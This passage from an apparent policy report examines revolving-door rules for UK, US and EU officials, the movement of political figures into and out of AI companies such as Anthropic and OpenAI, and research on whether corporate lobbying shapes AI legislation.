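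The main new penalty is that the prime minister can ask former ministers to repay the three months' salary they usually receive on leaving office if they seriously breach the rules. That is a small sum compared with what a large technology company can pay a senior adviser, and the Institute for Government points out that the government cannot force a former minister to repay it without new legislation. In *Business Interests*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Anderson (2025) said the government would expect ministers to sign waivers agreeing to repay. A court might enforce such a waiver, but Sunak left office before ministers had to consider signing one.

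It is also unclear which breaches count as serious. When asked for the criteria, Thomas-Symonds (2025) replied in *Public Sector* that the government handles such issues case by case. Thomas-Symonds (2025) named the prime minister as the ultimate judge in another written answer, *Former Ministers*. The prime minister deciding whether to punish a former minister will therefore often be a former colleague or a political opponent. For other breaches, Magnus writes to the person concerned and generally publishes the letter, much as ACOBA did.

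### How the United States and the European Union compare

US law has fewer limits on what former officials may do but much stronger penalties. Under section 207 of the federal criminal code, a former official may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific case, such as a contract or an investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. For one year, former senior officials also may not try to influence their old department on any matter. For former cabinet secretaries and vice-presidents, the ban lasts two years and also covers attempts to influence top officials elsewhere in the government. A wilful breach can lead to up to five years in prison.

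These bans mostly concern direct contact. A former official can usually start advising an AI company on its lobbying the day after leaving, as long as somebody else speaks to the government. Sunak's conditions were stricter in this respect because they limited the advice he could give in private. Section 207's permanent ban generally does not cover work on broad policy or legislation, so an official who helped write rules for all AI developers could lobby on them once the shorter ban expired. Section 207 does not apply to former presidents, so an American in Sunak's position could have joined Anthropic and lobbied for it immediately.

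Presidents have tried to fill these gaps with ethics pledges, which their appointees sign as a condition of the job. The pledges depend on executive orders, so a president can lift them just as officials start to leave. Bill Clinton introduced a five-year ban on lobbying one's old agency, then lifted it in his last weeks in office. Donald Trump did the same in his first term. Joe Biden's pledge extended the one-year ban to two years and, for one year, restricted behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and did not replace it.

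In the EU, former European commissioners must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take in the two years after leaving office. If the job relates to their old portfolio, the Commission consults an ethics committee before deciding whether to allow it. They may not lobby the Commission on that portfolio for two years, or three for a former president. The EU's Court of Justice can take away the pension of a commissioner who breaks the treaty duty to behave with integrity after leaving office.

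| | UK ministers | US senior officials | EU commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying ban | Two years, the whole government | One year, own department; two years and wider for cabinet members | Two years, own portfolio; three for the president |
| Check on the new job | Must seek and follow advice | None in general | Must notify the Commission, which can refuse |
| Limits on private advice | Possible | Few | Possible |
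| Strongest penalty | Request to repay three months' salary | Prison | Loss of pension |

The European rules resemble the British ones but carry a serious penalty, the loss of a pension, which the court has been reluctant to impose. In 2006 it found that Édith Cresson had breached her duties as a commissioner by favouring an acquaintance, but let her keep her pension. The EU also pays former commissioners part of their salary for up to two years, which makes it easier for them to wait before taking a new job.

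### Proposals for longer or binding limits

In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, suggested allowing lobbying bans of up to five years. It also wanted the rules written into the contracts of civil servants and political advisers, with a similar legal arrangement for ministers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog identifies four areas of regulation needing reform in interim report*. If that proved impractical, the committee said, the government should consider a law with civil penalties.

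David Cameron's lobbying for the finance company Greensill is the best argument for a longer ban. He left office in 2016, took a job with Greensill two years later, and in 2020 lobbied ministers, including the chancellor at the time, Rishi Sunak, to give it access to pandemic support schemes. The Institute for Government judged this to be within the letter of the rules, but a five-year ban would have prohibited it. The same ban would keep Sunak from lobbying until July 2029, by which time Britain may have decided what to do about frontier AI.

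A longer ban would achieve little if nobody could enforce it. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which succeeded the committee, recommended that the government explore sanctions, including against employers, and publish a central register of people and companies that seriously break the rules. Allott reports that the commission also heard evidence that the rules could not be enforced without criminal penalties. That evidence conflicts with the earlier suggestion of civil penalties, and lawyers would have to settle the point before Parliament could pass a law.

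The commission warned that a legally enforceable system could deter talented people from joining the public sector. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) replies that the government arguably should not employ people put off by fair and clear rules. That argument is weaker for jobs such as those at the AI Security Institute, which needs researchers who could earn far more at a developer and may want to return to one. If joining the institute for two years meant they could not work for a developer for the next five, many would refuse. Baroness Stuart, who heads the Civil Service Commission, also wants movement in and out of government to be "possible and positive", according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*.

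The objection is much weaker for ministers. Hardly anyone would turn down the chance to be prime minister because they could not lobby for a technology company five years later. A ban on lobbying also leaves most jobs open, including technical research at an AI developer. The government could apply the longest limits to ministers and the most senior officials, and shorter ones to specialists. It could also follow the EU and pay people while they cannot take certain work.

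Penalties for employers would also give them a financial reason to enforce the conditions themselves. An AI company gains from improper access and can afford a fine, and one that sells to the government might fear losing contracts more than a fine. Anthropic and Microsoft had already promised ACOBA in writing that they would respect Sunak's conditions, and the government could make such promises legally binding. It would still need a way to discover breaches, such as fuller records of whom ministers and their advisers talk to.

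## Who has moved from government to AI companies, and the dispute over it

Former politicians and officials now lead much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with governments. Most had left public office before joining. Matt Clifford, who chaired a British research agency, planned to keep that post while working for Anthropic, but dropped the plan within a week of it becoming public.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

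Clifford is an entrepreneur. According to Time, in 2024 he was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. He worked on AI for Rishi Sunak's government, then wrote the plan for expanding AI that Labour published in January 2025, and advised the prime minister on AI until July 2025. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI.

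Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, the science minister later told Parliament's science committee in a letter (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed safeguards. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain from anything he learned at ARIA.

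Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director for international affairs became public on 2 September. He was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack, he said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. The company defended the arrangement the same day, saying that ARIA and the business department had agreed to it, and that ARIA's executives decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

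On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government that Clifford was taking "a global lobbying role" and that staying at ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

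On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). According to Stan, the Guardian wrote that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, and insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be right, since he could see for himself that the criticism would continue.

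For the last two months the department agreed five further safeguards:

1. Clifford would step aside from discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.
2. He would not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA would be careful about sharing sensitive information on the company or the sector.
3. ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
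4. He would not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
5. He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using them.

### Why recusal failed

The officials who approved the August arrangement had a reasonable case, since many boards include people with outside interests who leave the room when those interests come up and contribute usefully to other discussions. McDonald did not explain in detail why officials had thought recusal would work for Clifford, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal.

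Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. At ARIA, the conflict could have affected many, because a grant to an AI start-up may help or hurt Anthropic even if nobody mentions the company. The September safeguards explicitly covered such indirect benefits.

Recusal also doesn't stop a chair from using information they already have. The campaigner Tom Darling points out in the openDemocracy article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026. ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford had agreed not to use this information, but outsiders had no way to check.

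The stricter rules would have been hard to keep permanently. ARIA could manage without new Anthropic partnerships for two months, but a ban lasting years would have cut the research agency off from a leading developer because of its chair's other job. A research post at Anthropic would also have raised concerns about confidential information, but Clifford's role made the conflict worse because he was going to manage the company's relations with governments, including the one that had appointed him. McDonald has asked officials to look at stronger procedures for handling conflicts of interest.

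### Other moves in Britain

Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined Anthropic a year later, according to *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) by the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). He works full-time in external affairs, helping to develop Anthropic's policy positions and approaching European organisations interested in its work. ACOBA barred him from dealing with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left government, unless the government contacted him first. It also barred him from trying to win business by lobbying contacts he had made in other governments, a limit it did not place on Sunak.

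Booth-Smith told ACOBA that he had applied for an advertised job. He had met Anthropic only once while in office, at a round table in May 2023 where he said nothing. The open competition makes it less likely that the job was a reward. Anthropic hired somebody else to deal with the UK government. The restrictions ended in May 2026, but as a member of the House of Lords he is still barred from paid lobbying.

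George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run "OpenAI for Countries", which helps governments build AI infrastructure such as data centres. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer said governments needed help understanding how AI fits into their economies and public services. The Information reports that the work also includes setting safety and cybersecurity standards. Osborne therefore discusses rules with the same governments that OpenAI wants as partners. He had been out of office for more than nine years, so the Business Appointment Rules no longer covered him. In a statement carried by The Independent, he said the initiative would help societies share the opportunity AI brings.

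Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister until 2015, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2018 to run global affairs and communications, and left in 2025. He has since joined the board of Nscale, a British AI cloud company with a $14 billion Microsoft contract. Clegg argues that the world needs credible AI companies outside China and the American west coast. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* agrees, but notes that he is well placed to profit if he is right.

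### Moves in the United States

Clifford's manager at Anthropic is Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who has worked for three presidential administrations. Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. Dastin reports in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar manages relations with the US government and other countries.

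In 2025 Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report was the basis for California's SB 53, a law that Anthropic supported. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and he gave up that role to join the company. Nothing public suggests that he had a job in mind when he worked on the report, which was stricter about independent evaluation than the final law. But Anthropic has hired one of the experts who advised on how to regulate it, and moves like this make people suspicious. He said on his appointment that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances.

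The Revolving Door Project counted 98 senior officials from Joe Biden's administration who had moved to the AI industry by 3 August 2026. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Several work on national security or sales to government. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

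Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) defines the industry broadly, to include chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms. Fewer than half of the people it found work for the three developers. It also leaves out officials who took jobs outside the industry. Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks.

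The Daily Beast reports that Anthropic also hired two former Biden aides who had worked on AI and national security. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Elizabeth Kelly worked at the White House and then became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. At Anthropic she has worked on socially useful applications of AI, which involves less contact with regulators than Cuéllar's job.

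Republicans have moved too. Dean Ball, the main drafter of President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He had argued against a central AI regulator before he joined the White House, so his OpenAI salary alone cannot explain his views. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

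| Person | Public post | Company post | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA; prime minister's AI adviser until 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Relations with governments outside North America |
| Tino Cuéllar | Co-leader of California's expert group, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Relations with governments worldwide |
| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister until 2015 | Facebook, 2018 | Policy and communications |
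| George Osborne | Chancellor until 2016 | OpenAI, 2025 | Infrastructure deals with governments |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official under Biden | OpenAI | National security partnerships |
| Joel Meyer | Homeland Security official under Biden | Anthropic | Work with federal agencies |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff until 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | Policy and outreach, excluding UK lobbying |
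| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, 2025 | OpenAI | Long-term policy thinking |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Socially useful applications |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff until 2021 | Anthropic, 2026 | Board member |

None of these jobs is technical. Journalists and campaigners look for well-known names, so they probably miss engineers who leave a government testing team for a developer. But the best-known moves are mostly into jobs dealing with governments.

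### From the industry into government

David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining an investor. The White House gave him ethics waivers. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. Sacks's spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest, saying that he had followed the ethics rules and that government work had cost him money.

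Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By June 2026 Sacks was stepping back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Scott Kupor, formerly Andreessen Horowitz's managing partner, runs the federal government's personnel office. Marc Andreessen sits on the president's science council. The Revolving Door Project considers the council a way for the industry to lobby without lobbyists, according to Common Dreams.

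An investor in office can have a more direct conflict of interest than a former official at a company. Sacks could influence policy himself, whereas Booth-Smith would have to persuade someone in government. The usual remedies are selling the shares or staying out of decisions that affect them. Recusal would have kept an AI adviser with investments across the industry from doing most of his job.

Jade Leung's move into government is easier to defend. She led governance work at OpenAI before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. The institute tests OpenAI's models, and someone who has worked at the company is more likely to know what to ask for. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she replaced Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's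 vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### The case against

Critics worry most about access. Darling writes that Clifford has the phone numbers of every senior British politician and official who matters, and that he got them because he was supposed to champion British companies. A start-up competing with Anthropic for a public contract lacks those contacts. Family connections raise a similar concern. In September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, to oversee policy and partnerships in the north-eastern states. Her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Democrats in the US Senate. Her job concerns state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

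Former officials also know how their old departments work. OpenAI employs two people from the Commerce Department office that handed out subsidies for chip factories, one of whom directed a $39 billion portfolio. They can tell OpenAI how officials judge an application without disclosing anything secret. This gives OpenAI an advantage over companies that have to guess, although former officials in any industry can offer their employers the same advantage.

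The charge that officials are lenient with a developer they hope to join is the hardest to test, and the known cases give it little support. ACOBA found no decision specific to Anthropic by Booth-Smith or Sunak, and many of Biden's staff lost their jobs because their party lost an election. But ACOBA looked for decisions about a particular company, so it would not have detected an official's reluctance to regulate the whole industry.

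Darling wants a statutory cooling-off period for policymakers who join the companies they dealt with. The Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic administration to keep people who went to AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That would discourage officials from treating a company job as a short break between governments, and it would also exclude people like Leung.

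### The case for

Very few people understand both frontier AI and government. Clifford told Time that until 2023 governments had ways of communicating with each other but not with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he helped to create channels with the companies. A developer whose staff have worked in a ministry can probably warn officials of a danger faster, because those staff know whom to call, although these are the same contacts that worry Darling.

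A company may also behave better if some of its managers have been responsible for public safety. This is plausible for someone like Kelly, who ran a testing body, but nobody has shown it. A former official who joins a company has to follow its strategy, and can leave if she disagrees.

People need to earn a living after leaving government, and barring them from their own field for years would be harsh on junior and technical staff. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service pushed some officials out, but says they could have found work outside AI or outside government relations. Most of the leading people traced in the Pirate Wires survey did find such jobs, which supports this argument. But not everyone can get a university post in AI policy, and it is unclear why an engineer should avoid the industry because a lobbyist might misuse his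 contacts.

### Whether employers pay for knowledge or contacts

Both sides would like to know whether companies that hire former officials are paying mainly for their expertise or their contacts. If it is expertise, the public loses little when an official moves, and may gain from better-informed companies. If it is contacts, the official is selling connections that came with a public job. Two studies of American lobbyists tried to separate the value of expertise from that of contacts.

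*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used disclosure records from 1998 to 2008 to follow lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator leaves office, a former aide loses a contact in the Senate but keeps their knowledge of policy and procedure. A sudden fall in the aide's lobbying revenue therefore measures what the contact was worth.

Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average as soon as the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist, and it did not recover. Unexpected departures alone showed a similar drop, which makes it unlikely that the lobbyists were already losing business for some other reason. For former aides to members of the House of Representatives, the drop was about 10% and statistically weak, perhaps because one representative has less power than one senator.

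So a single contact was worth roughly a quarter of these lobbyists' revenue. The rest could reflect expertise, but also other contacts, since an aide who spends years in the Senate gets to know many people there. Part of the lost revenue may even have been payment for knowledge of how that senator thought, which clients no longer needed.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi used federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008 to study what lobbyists did when politicians changed committees. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaigns. If a legislator moved from health care to defence, a connected lobbyist became more likely to start lobbying on defence, whereas an expert in health care would be expected to stay with health care.

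They also found that some lobbyists specialised in a subject and had connections to politicians of both parties, which suggests that legislators listened to them for their expertise. But they found a more consistent financial premium for connections than for expertise.

These results apply only partly to AI. Both studies cover Congress before 2009 and registered lobbyists, many of them working for outside clients, whereas Osborne and Cuéllar are company executives who also deal with governments abroad. People who understand frontier AI are also scarcer than health care and defence experts were in 1999, so a developer may pay more for knowledge than a hospital chain would. Neither study measured whether lobbyists changed a law.

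Anthropic's own hiring provides rougher evidence. In early 2025 it hired several of Biden's staff, who had just lost their contacts in the White House. That made them poor choices for gaining access to the Trump administration. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reports that the hires annoyed Trump's AI advisers. A former Trump official called the company "a safe haven for Biden officials" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm's federal AI vendor list*). Sacks was still attacking the hires in March 2026, in a post viewed nearly 60 million times, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Anthropic presumably valued what these people knew or agreed with them, though it may also have wanted access to the next Democratic administration.

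Anthropic later acquired political contacts as well. By June 2025 it was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations. It appointed Liddell to its board in February 2026, and has since paid Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump. It apparently needed both expertise and access, and got them from different people.

Companies do not publish what they pay individual policy staff, so researchers cannot repeat the 2012 study on them. But the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections offers another test. If developers now compete to hire people who have Democratic connections but know little about AI, that will be a sign that they are paying for those connections.

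## What the evidence shows about whether influence works

California's records show that companies have changed the wording of AI bills. It is much harder to prove that lobbying decides whether a law exists at all. Studies of lobbying on other subjects find that money rarely predicts who wins, although lobbying can still be a very good investment.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Companies lobby hardest when a government threatens them, so heavy spending often coincides with bad results for them. "A year ago, companies were lobbying on AI in the abstract," said Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, in an article on the website of Mehlman Consulting, also a lobbying firm. He attributed the growth in lobbying since then to government action, including the June order against Anthropic's models.

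Lobbyists also work mostly with officials who already agree with them. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes officials and lobbyists as a team, in which the official can put a proposal on the agenda and the lobbyist has time for research and publicity. An official's vote for the proposal is therefore not evidence that the lobbyist persuaded them, though the lobbyist may well have helped it pass.

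Several groups often want the same result, as with the veto of California's SB 1047, and nobody can test what the decision would have been if one of them had stayed silent.

When no bill is introduced, there is even less to study. A minister may drop an idea because she expects companies to object, even if none of them has contacted her. Most research misses such cases because it starts from issues on which groups lobbied. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), published in *Policy Studies Journal*, tries to fill this gap by examining how far interest groups believe they get what they want at different levels of lobbying.

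### What each method can establish

The simplest way to look for influence is to compare what a company requested with the final text. This shows whether the company got what it wanted, but not why. A match is better evidence of influence if the request was specific and the change came soon afterwards. For example, Anthropic suggested a $10 million threshold for SB 1047 three weeks before it appeared in the bill.

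Researchers can also trace a decision through drafts, emails and interviews. This shows the order of events and sometimes an official's stated reason for a change. But lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their success to clients, officials have a motive to play it down, and nobody keeps a record of most phone calls.

A natural experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. The researcher looks for an event that changes a company's access for reasons unrelated to the company, then checks whether its success changes too. The 2012 study of lobbyists whose former senator left office used this method, but it measured the lobbyists' revenue, not their effect on laws. The economist Logeart (2025) used the turnover of European Union policymakers between terms and found that organisations with access to policymakers were more likely to get what they wanted, especially if they had more meetings or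 met higher-ranking officials. Political connections explained this better than the information lobbyists supplied.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023. The figure for senior Commission officials was 86%. These figures measure access, and Logeart's study gives some reason to think that access matters, although it was not specifically about AI.

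Surveys of officials show what they believe persuades them. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Their answer is believable, but an official swayed by the hope of a job would be unlikely to say so in a survey.

### Studies of AI policy from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed comparison of lobbying requests with a legal text is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. It covers eight changes that the European Commission proposed to EU digital laws in November 2025. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) counts seven of them as close to the positions of large technology companies. *Article by article* attributes the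 eighth, on automated decisions, to insurers.

Some of the Commission's proposals match industry requests very closely. The trade group Dot Europe asked that companies not have to register AI systems they had judged to be low-risk, and the Commission proposed deleting that duty. The match is looser for Google's request that companies be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take disproportionate effort to answer. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access, a change the German government had sought.

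The campaigners started from the Commission's changes and looked for requests that resembled them, so requests that failed are mostly missing. Meta, for example, wanted to pause the whole AI Act, but the analysis counts this as support for delaying part of it. The analysis also compares requests with a proposal, not a law. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained in June that national governments were giving more discretion to the data regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary, a change the technology companies had not asked for.

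Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite fewer sources than universities or civil society groups in comments to US agencies. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to commenters' own work, and ten of those 38 were businesses. The sample leaves out attachments shorter than two pages, which removed most comments from individuals. All 40 government requests in the study led to an official response, but Tran and colleagues did not check whether the comments changed those responses.

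Research on US rules in general suggests caution in treating an agency's citation of a comment as evidence of influence. One study that Tran and colleagues review covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text. The study argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. Other researchers, however, have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

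Birhane and colleagues' count of 249 instances of capture in news articles has a reliability problem. Two researchers read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on how the articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters.

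Some researchers use language models to read thousands of lobbying documents. A model can give a document the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing, a problem that *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines. The study uses 857 submissions on the EU's plans for AI regulation from 2020 and 2021. Only 348 contained both free text and the organisation's own ratings of its concerns, so the researchers could check the model's reading against those ratings for fewer than half of the submissions.

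*Lost in Translation* (2025) examines government consultations on AI in three countries and concludes that policymakers are "not really listening" to citizens. In Australia, individuals sent 161 of the responses and companies sent 106. The finding doesn't prove that governments do what companies ask, since they may ignore both groups.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The best evidence against the idea that money buys policy is a study of 98 randomly chosen US policy issues by Frank Baumgartner, Beth Leech and three other political scientists. They conducted more than 300 interviews around 2000, collected data on more than 1,200 organisations and followed each issue for four years. Leech and colleagues report that the correlations between an organisation's resources and its success were close to zero. The richer side won 45% to 56% of the time, depending on how they measured resources.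 According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the project's book, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

One reason is that rich organisations often had poor allies and rich opponents. If a telephone company and a small consumer group campaign together, they win or lose together, so their individual wealth cannot predict the result well.

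Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. In 1999, for example, nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% telephone tax introduced to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had money, public support and no organised opposition, and only two members of the House voted against abolishing it. But the Senate ran out of time, the president vetoed a larger bill that might have included the measure, and the budget surplus then disappeared.

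One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. The better-resourced side won six of the seven cases where it defended existing policy, and got a change in five of the twelve where it challenged that policy. The president's position mattered more than money. The researchers estimated that defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years fell from 88% to 29% if the administration wanted to change it.

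Where no frontier AI law exists, as in Britain and at the federal level in the United States, opponents of regulation have the advantage of defending the status quo. A bill needs a sponsor, a majority and time on the legislative calendar, and it fails if any one of these is missing. On this evidence, President Trump's dislike of strict rules has probably helped opponents more than their lobbying budgets have. Once a law passes, its supporters have the advantage. Companies that want to weaken California's law or the EU's AI Act now have to build a majority, as do companies that want Congress to override state laws.

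The study may underestimate how much money matters in AI policy. Its interviews predate super PACs, and the laws it took as its starting point may already have reflected earlier victories by wealthy groups. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the study's 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether its findings still hold. AI lobbying may also be less balanced than the lobbying in the study. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, found that 91 of the top 100 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025 were corporations or their trade associations. But these companies also oppose one another, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards outspent the industry's side in the 2026 elections.

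### What lobbying can earn

A 2004 US law let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that companies that had lobbied for the law gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. The drug maker Eli Lilly reported spending $8.5 million on lobbying and saved over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

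This figure comes from a campaign that succeeded, and a similar calculation for a failed campaign would show a total loss. A company could also use the tax break without having lobbied for it, so Eli Lilly's own spending did not necessarily earn the $2 billion. Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knew whether returns this high were normal.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) avoided the first problem by including all federal energy legislation in one two-year Congress, whether or not it passed. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law. The average return on lobbying spending was still more than 130%.

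Both results can be true because the stakes are so large. Suppose a safety law would cost a developer $1 billion. Lobbying that lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $10 million, about five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Lobbying can therefore be rational for a company even if it usually makes no difference. In a summary of the research, Kang (2015) acknowledged that lobbying may also keep policies off the agenda, an effect the estimate leaves out.

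The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which failed in Congress in 2010. According to the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, they used a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, to estimate how much each company would gain or lose from the bill. They compared these estimates with what the companies spent on lobbying. emLab, an environmental research group in California, reports that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. Overall, lobbying cut the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points.

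That fits the defender's advantage found in the study of 98 issues, though the estimate covers one bill and depends on a model of how lobbying works. Repeating the estimate for AI would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price while California debated its bills, and US lobbying reports do not separate spending by issue.

### Public opinion as a limit

In a 2025 Pew survey that Bloomberg Government cites, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2026, 73% of respondents to one poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and more than half the voters in a November exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, and they concern worry and voting more than any particular law. A British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite dealt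 more directly with the law, and 72% of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

A legislator can do a company a favour at little political risk when voters aren't paying attention. Once voters care about the subject, an opponent can use the favour in a television advertisement, and the company's support may lose the legislator more votes than its money can win. Hashim and Irwin probably went too far when they argued in October that voters so clearly wanted AI regulation that no amount of super PAC money could overcome it, because party explains most of the election results. But after the election Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, which would weaken the super PACs' main threat.

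Public attention does much less to limit developers' influence over the details of a law. Voters may insist on an AI law but have no view on whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days. Attention does not guarantee a law either. In the study of 98 issues, well-publicised issues were not significantly more likely to end in a change of policy.

### Sorting the episodes

In the table below, "documented" means a decision-maker or official record connects a change to companies' requests. "Plausible" means the outcome suited companies but has other good explanations. "Contradicted" means the result went against what the companies or their political groups sought.

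| Episode | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to SB 1047, 2024 | Documented | The sponsor named Anthropic's concerns, and the changes closely match its letter |
| Late changes to SB 53, 2025 | Documented | Legislative staff wrote that they addressed opponents' concerns |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Plausible | Academics and members of Congress also objected |
| Rewriting of New York's RAISE Act | Plausible | The governor had her own reason to match California |
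| Trump's order against state AI laws, 2025 | Plausible | Companies wanted preemption, but so did he |
| EU treatment of general-purpose models | Plausible | OpenAI's requests mostly match the Act, but also the Commission's first draft |
| EU delay to high-risk rules | Plausible | Technical standards were late, and governments wanted more time |
| Delay to Britain's AI bill | Plausible, but weak | No public record shows a company asking for it |
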